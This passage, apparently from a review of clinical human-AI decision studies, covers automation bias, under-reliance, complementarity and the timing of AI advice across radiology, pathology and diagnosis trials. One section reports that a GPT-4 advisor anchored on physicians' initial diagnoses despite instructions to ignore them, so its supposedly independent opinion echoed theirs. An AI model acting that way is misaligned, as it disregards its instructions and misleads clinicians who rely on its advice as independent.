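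Errors also vary in plausibility. Chanda and colleagues had physicians judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When CORA was wrong and physicians saw no support for its answer, they kept 23 of their 25 right answers. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

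Wrong advice is also harder to catch when it concerns a part of the X-ray that doctors tend to overlook. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays, two of them with wrong advice. Accuracy depended especially on the advice for two patients whose abnormalities lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where they are often missed. On another X-ray, both groups did fairly well even when the advice was wrong. An experimenter who gives wrong advice on X-rays like that one will report less over-reliance than one who gives it on X-rays with easily missed abnormalities, even if the doctors and the error rate are the same.

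The experiment by Gaube and colleagues gives little evidence that susceptibility to wrong advice is a stable trait, or that a hospital could screen for it with a short test. They called 28% of the radiologists "susceptible" because they misdiagnosed every case with wrong advice, while another 28% got every such case right. But each radiologist had only two such cases, and the group got about half of them right. If every radiologist had had an even chance on each case, 25% would have been wrong on both and 25% right on both.

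### When outcomes appear to confirm a false label

Doctors often learn later how a patient fared, which could help them notice when a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease, one at a time. A supposed AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

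In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians still gave the drug more often to patients labelled as highly sensitive, and afterwards judged it more effective for them. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, and physicians did not realise this.

Acting on a false label can produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose a physician treats 24 of 30 patients labeled "high sensitivity" and 15 of 30 labeled "low sensitivity". About 18 patients in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second will recover, but only because she treated fewer patients in the second group. To discover that the label is false, she has to compare only the patients she treated, 70% of whom recovered in each group. A hospital could run this comparison automatically so that physicians don't have to keep count themselves.

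The physicians had no patient histories and no information about how accurate the AI was, so they had little else to base their decisions on. A doctor on a ward would know more about each patient but would see outcomes later and less reliably. Physicians who rated this AI as more reliable, or who felt more positive about AI in general, did not differ clearly from the others in how much the label affected whom they treated.

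### Experience, confidence and time pressure

More experienced clinicians usually do better when the advice is wrong, but partly because they start from a higher level. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice changed as follows:

| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
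| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

The most experienced doctors lost at least as many points of accuracy as any other group. Because they started higher, this was about a third of their accuracy, while students lost about half of theirs. Experience therefore gave some protection, but the most experienced doctors still ended up about as accurate as unaided students. In the mammography experiment, the gap between very experienced and inexperienced radiologists given wrong advice may likewise reflect skill at reading mammograms as well as resistance to the advice.

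In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real case records each and, for two of the records, software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had completed their training were right 67% of the time. But the percentages imply only about ten decisions with wrong advice. The trained clinicians also did worse when the software was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which suggests that differences between the cases mattered as much as the advice. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

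Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that ranges from 0 to 1. They grouped participants into four levels of experience, and reliance scores were 0.06 lower with each higher level. The score covers both good and bad advice, so the most experienced pathologists may have resisted more errors, ignored more useful estimates, or both. *What's the Difference?* (Mentzou et al., 2026) cites another experiment in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations.

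Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Among the Swedish participants, average confidence rose with the AI when its advice was right. When the advice was wrong, confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale even though accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants were less confident on those photographs than on the others, so a low rating could mark a case as worth a second opinion, but a doctor could not tell from it that the advice had made her less accurate.

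Time pressure made pathologists rely more on the AI, but it did not make them switch from right to wrong answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Pathologists abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 19 times in each condition.

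The reversals made under time pressure missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 errors, which varied widely in size, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

Time pressure may even help in one respect. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an earlier pathology study (2024), found that pathologists were more likely to stick with a mistake when the AI's estimate matched it, an effect called false confirmation. Mentzou et al. report that time pressure weakened this effect. A countdown also doesn't reproduce hospital conditions well, because pressure there comes from a long queue and pathologists can still decide which cases get extra time.

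### Giving right advice too little weight

The strongest evidence for under-reliance comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had them read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible abnormality, a radiologist estimated its probability, then said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged the radiologists and the AI against the average opinion of five chest specialists who had read the same X-rays with the histories.

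The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their probabilities towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, by contrast, did improve their accuracy. Accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were highly confident and worsened when they were uncertain. The predictions also made uncertain radiologists more accurate, but made those who were already confident less accurate.

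Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how a reader combines two sources of evidence:

Log-odds after advice = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds before advice

For a perfectly rational reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to her own. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for cases where *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning that the reader gives the AI too little weight compared with her own view. They found that radiologists did this and also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same film.

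Suppose an emergency doctor thinks a shadow is 60% likely to be pneumonia, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI then gives a score that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If that score were entirely new evidence, she should multiply her odds by four, to 6 to 1, or 86%. But the score may reflect the same shadow. Among films she already rates as 60% likely to show pneumonia, the score might be only 1.5 times as common in patients who have it, and her odds should then rise only to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

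Suppose she treats the AI's advice as independent evidence but gives it half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5). She then multiplies her odds by two, the square root of four, instead of by four, which gives 75%. That is too low if the advice is based on something she hadn't seen, and too high if it is based only on what she had. So a doctor who generally underweights AI advice can still be swayed too far by it on a particular film.

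Double-counting evidence that both the doctor and the AI have used is a more dangerous mistake than giving the AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a doctor who only underweights the advice will still make better decisions with the AI than without it. If the doctor also double-counts shared evidence, the AI can make some decisions worse. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but could aggravate the double counting. Designers would do better to show what information the AI has used, so that doctors can judge how much of it they have already taken into account.

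### Which mistake costs more

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 patients. Participants reviewed each case three times, once without AI and twice with different forms of advice. Rejecting right advice lowered their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Rejecting right advice was also associated with high uncertainty, so the participants who most needed help often did not take it.

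Other experiments showed the same pattern. In the eardrum experiment, participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 746 times and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 174 times. In the dermatology experiment, the counts were 61 and 17. The main reason is that the AI was usually right in both experiments, so participants had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Relative to the number of chances to make each mistake, the Swedish participants made both at similar rates.

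Whether over-reliance or under-reliance causes more errors depends on the tool's accuracy. If the Swedish participants had behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, over-reliance would have caused more errors only if the AI's accuracy were below about 58% (or 67%, using the lower estimate of under-reliance). Over-reliance will therefore almost certainly cause more errors in a trial where half of the advice is deliberately wrong, while under-reliance usually will in a trial of an accurate commercial tool.

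The dispute also concerns the baseline for comparison. Without AI, clinicians would probably have made the 746 uncorrected errors anyway, whereas the 174 abandoned right answers were mostly new mistakes. The 174 are therefore more relevant to whether a tool harms patients who would otherwise have been safe, and the 746 to how much benefit a hospital is missing from a tool it has already bought. Neither count reflects severity. Ten needless follow-up scans may matter less than one missed bleed, so a buyer should weigh the errors by their consequences before deciding which kind to design against.

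### When clinician and AI are better than either alone

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define complementarity as a final accuracy above both the AI's and the clinician's own. If the clinician never departs from an answer that she and the AI share, this comes down to two comparisons:

- She beats the AI if she keeps more right answers against wrong advice than she keeps wrong answers against right advice.
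- She beats her unaided self if right advice corrects more of her errors than wrong advice overturns her right answers.

The dermatologists met only one of these conditions. They corrected 110 errors after right advice and abandoned 17 right answers after wrong advice, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they kept 61 wrong answers despite right advice and only 31 right answers despite wrong advice, so they remained less accurate than CORA, which was right 87.5% of the time by the same counts. The Swedish participants also improved with the AI but finished well below its 86% accuracy.

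Both conditions require the clinician and the AI to make different mistakes. If they misread the same films, neither can correct the other, however accurate they are. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and found that a pair could achieve complementarity even when clinicians showed automation bias, as long as their errors and the AI's were largely unrelated. They also describe a "dominance trap", where a much stronger AI makes complementarity harder to achieve because clinicians correct it less.

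Even without any change in behaviour, a stronger AI leaves a clinician less room to improve on it. Take a doctor who is right on 70 films out of 100 and makes errors unrelated to the AI's:

| | AI right on 80 films | AI right on 95 films |
|---|---|---|
| Films that only the doctor gets right | 14 | 3.5 |
| Films that only the AI gets right | 24 | 28.5 |
| Share of right advice she must accept on those films to beat the AI, if she also rejects all wrong advice | More than 42% | More than 88% |

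With the better AI, she has to keep her rejections of right advice below one in eight of the films she misread, even if she is never misled by a wrong suggestion. In practice some will mislead her, and she will also share some of the AI's errors. Both lower that limit. To stay within it, she needs some sign, in each disagreement, of whether she or the AI is more likely to be right. This might be a fact the AI never received, such as a persistent cough or a recent operation.

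### When the AI alone is more accurate

Language models have already created this situation for some written cases. In the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to the model raised physicians' scores only from 74% to 76%, while the model alone scored 92%. Later trials found larger benefits but no complementarity. *AI Consilium* (2026) found that physicians managed patients better with GPT-4 but did not automatically outperform it, and a 2026 trial found the same for diagnosis, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap between physicians and AI has probably widened.

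Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform either the AI alone or the best clinicians alone.

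In a JAMA essay that draws on both analyses, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that autonomous AI may soon provide better care than physicians using AI in some areas. They predict that it could be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record, so a model's score doesn't measure that part of the work, which a physician might do better or worse than the model. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, one as chief executive of a company in the field and the other as an investor.

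An average across experiments doesn't rule out that doctors and AI do better together than either alone in a particular clinic, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they do. When the AI is clearly better than the doctor, having her check every output is a safeguard only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces by overriding correct advice, and a hospital can count both.

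### Giving each case to a clinician or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that if radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own so poorly, a hospital might do better to let the AI decide some cases alone and have radiologists read the others without seeing its output. They used their data to compare three options for each level of the AI's prediction: AI alone, radiologist alone, and radiologist with AI. They chose the option that minimized the combined total of expected harm from errors and radiologist time. Most cases went to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI.

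If radiologists were perfectly rational, every case sent to them would come with AI assistance, because extra information could only help. The recommendation therefore holds only if their mistakes are hard to correct. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence properly, many more cases would go to them with AI assistance. Participants had read about the algorithm's accuracy and seen 50 examples, and about 60% had used AI tools before, so inexperience alone does not explain the mistakes. But the experiment did not test whether months of practice with feedback on the same tool would reduce them. Experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on outcomes might not be enough.

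The AI helped radiologists little here, but clinicians improved by roughly ten points with AI advice in the eardrum and dermatology experiments, and in lung pathology they gained more than they lost. Withholding advice in cases like these would lose those gains. The case for letting the AI decide alone is stronger than the case for withholding advice, because the AI was still more accurate than the clinicians it advised in the eardrum and dermatology experiments.

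The accuracy measure is also limited, because "right" meant agreeing with the averaged opinion of the five specialists, and many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI would be counted as wrong if it detected something that all five missed, and would get too much credit if it made the same error they did. The results held under several other ways of combining expert opinions, but these could not reveal an error the experts shared.

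Time savings are harder to achieve than the calculation implies, because it treats each abnormality separately and focuses on two broad categories for which the AI gave predictions. A real film may show many other things. If the AI decides whether the heart is enlarged but a radiologist must still check the same film for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time.

Radiologists might also read differently once the system was in place. In the experiment, they saw an ordinary mix of patients. Under delegation, they would know that the AI had found every film they received difficult, and that knowledge is a form of advice. They would also see fewer clear-cut cases, which could change how readily they call a film abnormal. A hospital could test this before letting the AI decide anything, by sorting films as the policy would and having radiologists read the difficult ones while a second team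 reads all the films.

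## Choosing when the advice appears and how much thought it demands

A hospital that shows clinicians AI advice has to choose when they see it. In an AI-first workflow, the emergency doctor sees the label "possible consolidation" before she answers. In a human-first workflow, she commits to an answer, then sees the label and may change her mind. Simultaneous advice appears with the X-ray. It counts as AI-first because she has it before she answers, though she may examine the X-ray before reading the label. On-request advice stays hidden unless she asks for it.

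| Timing | Main benefit | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Points out at once a finding the doctor might have missed | She searches the unmarked parts of the film less |
| Human-first | Leaves her to search the whole film herself | She defends her first answer against right advice |
| Simultaneous | Lets her check the film and the advice against each other | Either of the above, depending on where she looks first |
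| On-request | Takes no time on cases she finds easy | She does not ask when she is confident but wrong |

Showing AI advice first anchors the search, since readers look less closely where there is no mark. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer, and they spent less time looking at these cases.

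Radiologists who start from someone else's marks correct many of the errors in them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had already marked. The second readers cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). After accounting for whether the first reader was right, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high after an AI as after a radiologist. But this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, so final accuracy was lower after the AI (80.8%) than after a radiologist (85.0%). Second readers also corrected errors more often when they were told who had made the marks (19% of all cases, compared with 14% when they were not told), which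 is a reason to label AI marks clearly.

Showing the AI's advice after the doctor has made her own judgement can anchor her on her first answer, or just reassure her if the AI agrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms alone and then saw the AI's output. When they changed a grade, they gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

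Giving advice only on request avoids one source of resistance, since people may hold more firmly to their opinion when unsolicited advice contradicts it. But a doctor who has overlooked a pneumothorax has no reason to ask for advice.

### Seventy clinicians and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two main workflows in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could see the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the human-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, gave the model the case and their answers, and then decided whether to revise their answers. In both groups, the model could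 also describe where it and the physician disagreed.

Physicians averaged 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the human-first group, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The 75% comes from the human-first group's initial answers, so part of that group's gain may reflect a second look at the case. The 3-point difference between the workflows could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below about 10 points.

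The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly. The groups scored about the same on listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

These results slightly favour AI-first advice, but the model alone scored about as well on these cases as the physicians who used it. When a model performs this well, any workflow that makes physicians follow its advice more often will tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the advice, so their trial cannot show which workflow protects better against bad advice.

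In the human-first group, physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw the advice in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Physicians in the AI-first group may have been misled just as often, but this can't be measured because they recorded no answer before seeing the advice.

In the human-first group, the model also seems to have anchored on the physician's diagnoses, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard them. They compared the model's suggestions with physicians' initial diagnoses in 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A physician in this position thinks she is getting an independent second opinion, but the advice partly repeats her own diagnoses.

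A designer can prevent the physician's answer from influencing the advice by having the model diagnose the case before it receives her answer. The system then hides the model's diagnosis until she commits to her own.

### Eight radiologists reading prostate scans

Experts may not revise an answer they have already given, even when they should. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists look for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first study, the radiologists read 75 scans, giving their own answer on each before seeing the AI's. They initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 scans each, and switched to its answer on fewer than five of those (20%). When they kept their own answer despite disagreeing with the AI, they were right only 44% of the time.

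At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 scans with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. Fifty of these scans came from the first study. On those 50, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Median time per scan | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 62.5% | 123 seconds | 3.34 |
| Human-first | 65.7% | 145 seconds | 3.35 |
| AI-first | 64.7% | 116 seconds | 3.43 |
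| AI alone | 70.0% | | |

AI-first reading took radiologists about half a minute less per scan than human-first reading. They were also slightly more confident with AI-first reading, but their accuracy was not clearly different.

Chen and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. Before the second study, which showed the AI's advice first, each radiologist saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how often they had changed their mind correctly. All of them had also practiced on the same kind of scan by then. Final agreement with the AI was a little higher in the second study (78.4% against 75.5%), which could reflect the timing, the feedback, the practice or the 50 new scans.

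Asking radiologists to answer first may have an advantage when a hospital combines several readers' answers. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight final answers to each scan. In the human-first study, the vote was right on 73.3% of scans and the AI on 69.3%. In the AI-first study, the vote was right on 75.0% and the AI on 76.0%. Readers who all start from the same AI answer may share more of its errors, so a vote would correct fewer of them. But the two studies used partly different scans, and few hospitals can have eight radiologists read the same scan.

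### Serial and concurrent use in endocrinology

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that clinicians moved further from their own judgement when they committed to a diagnosis first, the opposite of what the prostate studies might suggest. The team tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult reports of hormone and related disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed the model's output (serial use). Three other junior specialists and three residents saw the case and the output together (concurrent use).

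Accuracy was similar in the two groups. Physicians got the main diagnosis right in 48% to 56% of cases in the serial group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group. The model alone was right in 57%. Residents gained the most from using the model, reaching 49% to 62%, compared with an average of 23% for residents without it.

Physicians in the serial group ended up right on nearly the same cases as the model. One was right and the other wrong in only 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% in the concurrent group. Physicians in the concurrent group were right on more cases that the model got wrong, but they also missed more diagnoses that it got right.

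Huang and colleagues suggest that late advice moves physicians towards the model's answer, while early advice adds ideas and leaves them more independent. This is possible, since a physician who has already studied a case can spend the whole second look on the AI's answer. But the groups were tiny and consisted of different people, and half of the concurrent group were residents. One specialist who resisted the advice could shift the range considerably. The study shows that advice given after a physician's initial answer can still influence them strongly, so a hospital should not assume that answering first will keep its doctors independent.

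### Wrong advice before or after the first answer

To test whether committing to a judgment first prevents over-reliance, researchers need to give clinicians the same kind of wrong advice before and after they commit. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led a 2026 experiment that did this, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suspicion grades by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

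When the wrong grade came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), which Pesapane's team called automation bias. When it came after their own reading, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%), which the team called anchoring-related revision bias. (The second name is confusing, because a reader anchored on her first answer would have kept it. Both are over-reliance in the sense used here.)

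The difference is 2 percentage points. Even if all the readings were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −8 to 12 points, so the experiment gives no good evidence that committing to an answer first protected radiologists. The human-first figure may also make that workflow look better than it was, because it counts only correct answers that radiologists gave up, whereas the AI-first figure may include mistakes they would have made alone. If some first answers were already wrong, radiologists gave up more than 33.9% of their correct ones.

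AuntMinnieEurope reports that a safer workflow may still require clinicians to make and record a first reading without AI. The record would let a hospital see which answers the AI changed, but the results give less support to the idea that recording a first reading prevents those changes. The results are also a poor guide to rates in ordinary screening, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a working system would be. Adding heat maps roughly halved both kinds of error, though this finding concerns what to display rather than when to display it.

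### Making people think before they accept

Committing first is one example of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes the user think before accepting advice. Before medical AI, doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" (pauses to reconsider a diagnosis) to interrupt habitual thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

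Participants saw photographs of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They committed to an answer first, then saw the suggestion and could update their answer.
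- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice at once agreed with it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those with a forcing design agreed 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between having participants commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

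Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them. They rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice and, on average, gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use them, although these last two differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose between designs by asking its staff which they preferred might therefore pick the one that misled them most.

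The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully right answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier half of the task, identifying the ingredient. Forcing people to think may help only as far as they are able and willing to work out the answer.

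### Comparison images and a pop-up for doctors

Clinical versions of the idea have had weaker results. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried to encourage doctors to check the AI's suggestions by showing them examples. When the AI suggested a pneumothorax, for instance, the software also displayed four X-rays on which physicians had confirmed one, so that the doctor could compare them with her patient's. In the experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays with different kinds of help.

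| Help | Accuracy on films the AI got right | Accuracy on films the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and four comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The images may have helped doctors accept correct advice, but the 5-point gain is well within the margin of error. They made no difference when the advice was wrong. Solomon and colleagues attribute the low scores on films the AI misread to excessive trust, but doctors without AI did no better on them, so those films were probably just hard to read.

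The software also left the doctor to make the comparison. She could glance at the images, take them as further support for the AI and move on. By contrast, the update design in the meal experiment showed the advice only after the participant had answered.

Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen but Influential*, tested a more direct interruption on ten general practitioners. Each worked through two written cases in a simulated patient record that offered diagnoses from GPT-4. In one case, a pop-up reminded the doctor of their responsibility, and the software then asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Four doctors changed the diagnosis only in the case with the pop-up, three did so in both cases, and three in neither. None reported noticing any difference between the two versions when asked afterwards.

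Hallaert and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but their test is unreliable with so few people. An exact test on the four doctors who behaved differently gives p = 0.125. More importantly, they counted modifications without establishing whether these made the diagnosis more accurate, so a pop-up that led doctors to change a correct diagnosis would score just as well. Some participants also accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with, so a reminder of responsibility does not reliably make a doctor act on her own view.

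### Arguing for two diagnoses

Another way to demand thought is the Judicial protocol, in which the software presents arguments for two competing diagnoses instead of recommending one, and the doctor decides between them, like a judge hearing both sides. Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025), describes one version in which a single system presents both cases and another in which two systems each present one. The second might seem more natural because human experts also disagree. In both versions, the arguments are meant to persuade and need not be sound.

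The software might give the emergency doctor reasons to think the shadow is pneumonia (its position and fuzzy edge), then reasons to think it is fluid from heart failure (the heart looks large). She can't accept both explanations, so she has to look at the film to choose between them.

Cabitza and colleagues tested the protocol on 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who looked for fractures on 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. Participants recorded a diagnosis, then saw one map of the areas that supported a fracture and another of the areas that counted against it. Experienced participants became more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). The reported gain was 0.24, presumably 24 percentage points. Confidence also rose, especially on complex cases. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because weighing evidence for and against a fracture was too demanding.

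The results are encouraging, but the experiment was very small. No comparison group received an ordinary recommendation or looked at the X-rays again without advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the competing maps. The main finding also concerns one subgroup and only just reaches statistical significance.

The experiment did not measure the sense of agency, which the researchers hoped the protocol would preserve. Fregosi explains that the group first wanted to check that the extra mental work would not make diagnoses worse. The group plans to measure agency in a follow-up, using the 22-item questionnaire described earlier. None of the timing experiments above reports a measure of agency either, so none of these studies tests the common belief that answering first keeps a doctor feeling in charge.

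Fregosi expects the Judicial protocol to strengthen the sense of agency but an ordinary recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses. For example, if an AI is right in 80% of cases, a doctor who follows its recommendations will also be right in 80%. If the software instead presents equally forceful arguments for both diagnoses, without showing which it rates as more likely, a doctor who can't tell which argument is better will be right only half the time. The protocol therefore suits doctors who can judge the arguments well, which fits the results for experienced and less experienced participants. A designer could reduce the loss of accuracy by showing the AI's recommendation after the doctor has chosen.

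### What the extra thought costs

The first drawback of delaying the advice is that cases take longer. Answering before seeing the advice added about 29 seconds per prostate scan compared with AI-first reading, or nearly ten minutes over a list of 20. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the human-first group took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the human-first procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds. A fixed 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to the day of a doctor who reads 100 films, most of it on films that she and the AI would have read correctly anyway.

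The second cost is that right advice may do less good. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, yet overall success at finding the ingredient hardly changed (56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing). Participants must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Since it was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply:

Immediate advice, when right = (56% − 0.25 × 8%) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

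Forcing, when right = (57% − 0.25 × 27%) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on questions with wrong advice and lowered it by about 5 points on questions with right advice. If these effects were the same regardless of how often the AI was wrong, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong one time in 20, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points.

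The exact threshold will not transfer from meals to medicine, and people may behave differently with a better AI. But the calculation shows why a feature that reduces over-reliance is not necessarily an improvement. A hospital that is more concerned about new errors than uncorrected ones could reasonably accept some loss. It could also use the forcing only for the kinds of cases its AI handles badly.

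A third drawback is habituation, which these experiments were too short to measure. The meal task took about 15 minutes, and each general practitioner saw the pop-up in a single case. Over months, a doctor may learn to dismiss a pop-up without reading it, or to click "normal" on every film to make the AI's answer appear. The occupation-guessing experiment described earlier found a similar drift over just 50 cases.

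A human-first system records doctors' answers before they see the AI's advice, so a hospital can detect when this step stops working. If these first answers become faster and less accurate than the doctors' readings without AI, the step has become a formality. The hospital could then ask for a first answer on only a random sample of films, so that doctors keep noticing the request.

### An emergency film and a clinic visit

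The strongest argument for AI-first advice in the emergency department is that some findings cannot wait. If the software detects a possible tension pneumothorax, it should alert the doctor immediately, because trapped air may stop the heart from filling while the film waits to be read. Speed also matters for the other patients waiting. On-request advice is a poor fit because the most dangerous film may look normal to a tired doctor, who then may not ask for advice.

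The argument for showing advice only after the doctor's own reading is that she would search the whole film before the software's boxes narrowed her attention. This matters most for findings outside the software's range, because it will not flag them later. As a compromise, the software could open the film without marks, let her record a quick impression with one click and then show the boxes. Recording the impression would take a few seconds rather than half a minute, and urgent alerts would skip this step. None of these studies tested such a brief commitment, and doctors might click without thinking on a busy night, so a hospital would need to compare missed findings with and without it.

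In a clinic visit, a general practitioner starts with a complaint, such as tiredness, and decides what to ask, examine and test. If the AI suggests an underactive thyroid before the patient has finished speaking, the doctor may ask about weight and cold hands but never about sleep or mood. These experiments could not detect this effect because their written cases came with the history and test results already collected. The risk is still a good reason to withhold the AI's suggestions until the doctor has taken the history and noted two or three possible diagnoses.

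Less experienced doctors have more to gain from early suggestions because they may not think of a rare disease themselves. The residents who used PULSE concurrently did well on rare-disease cases. The software could suggest questions for less experienced doctors to ask during the visit and withhold its top diagnosis until they have written down their own.

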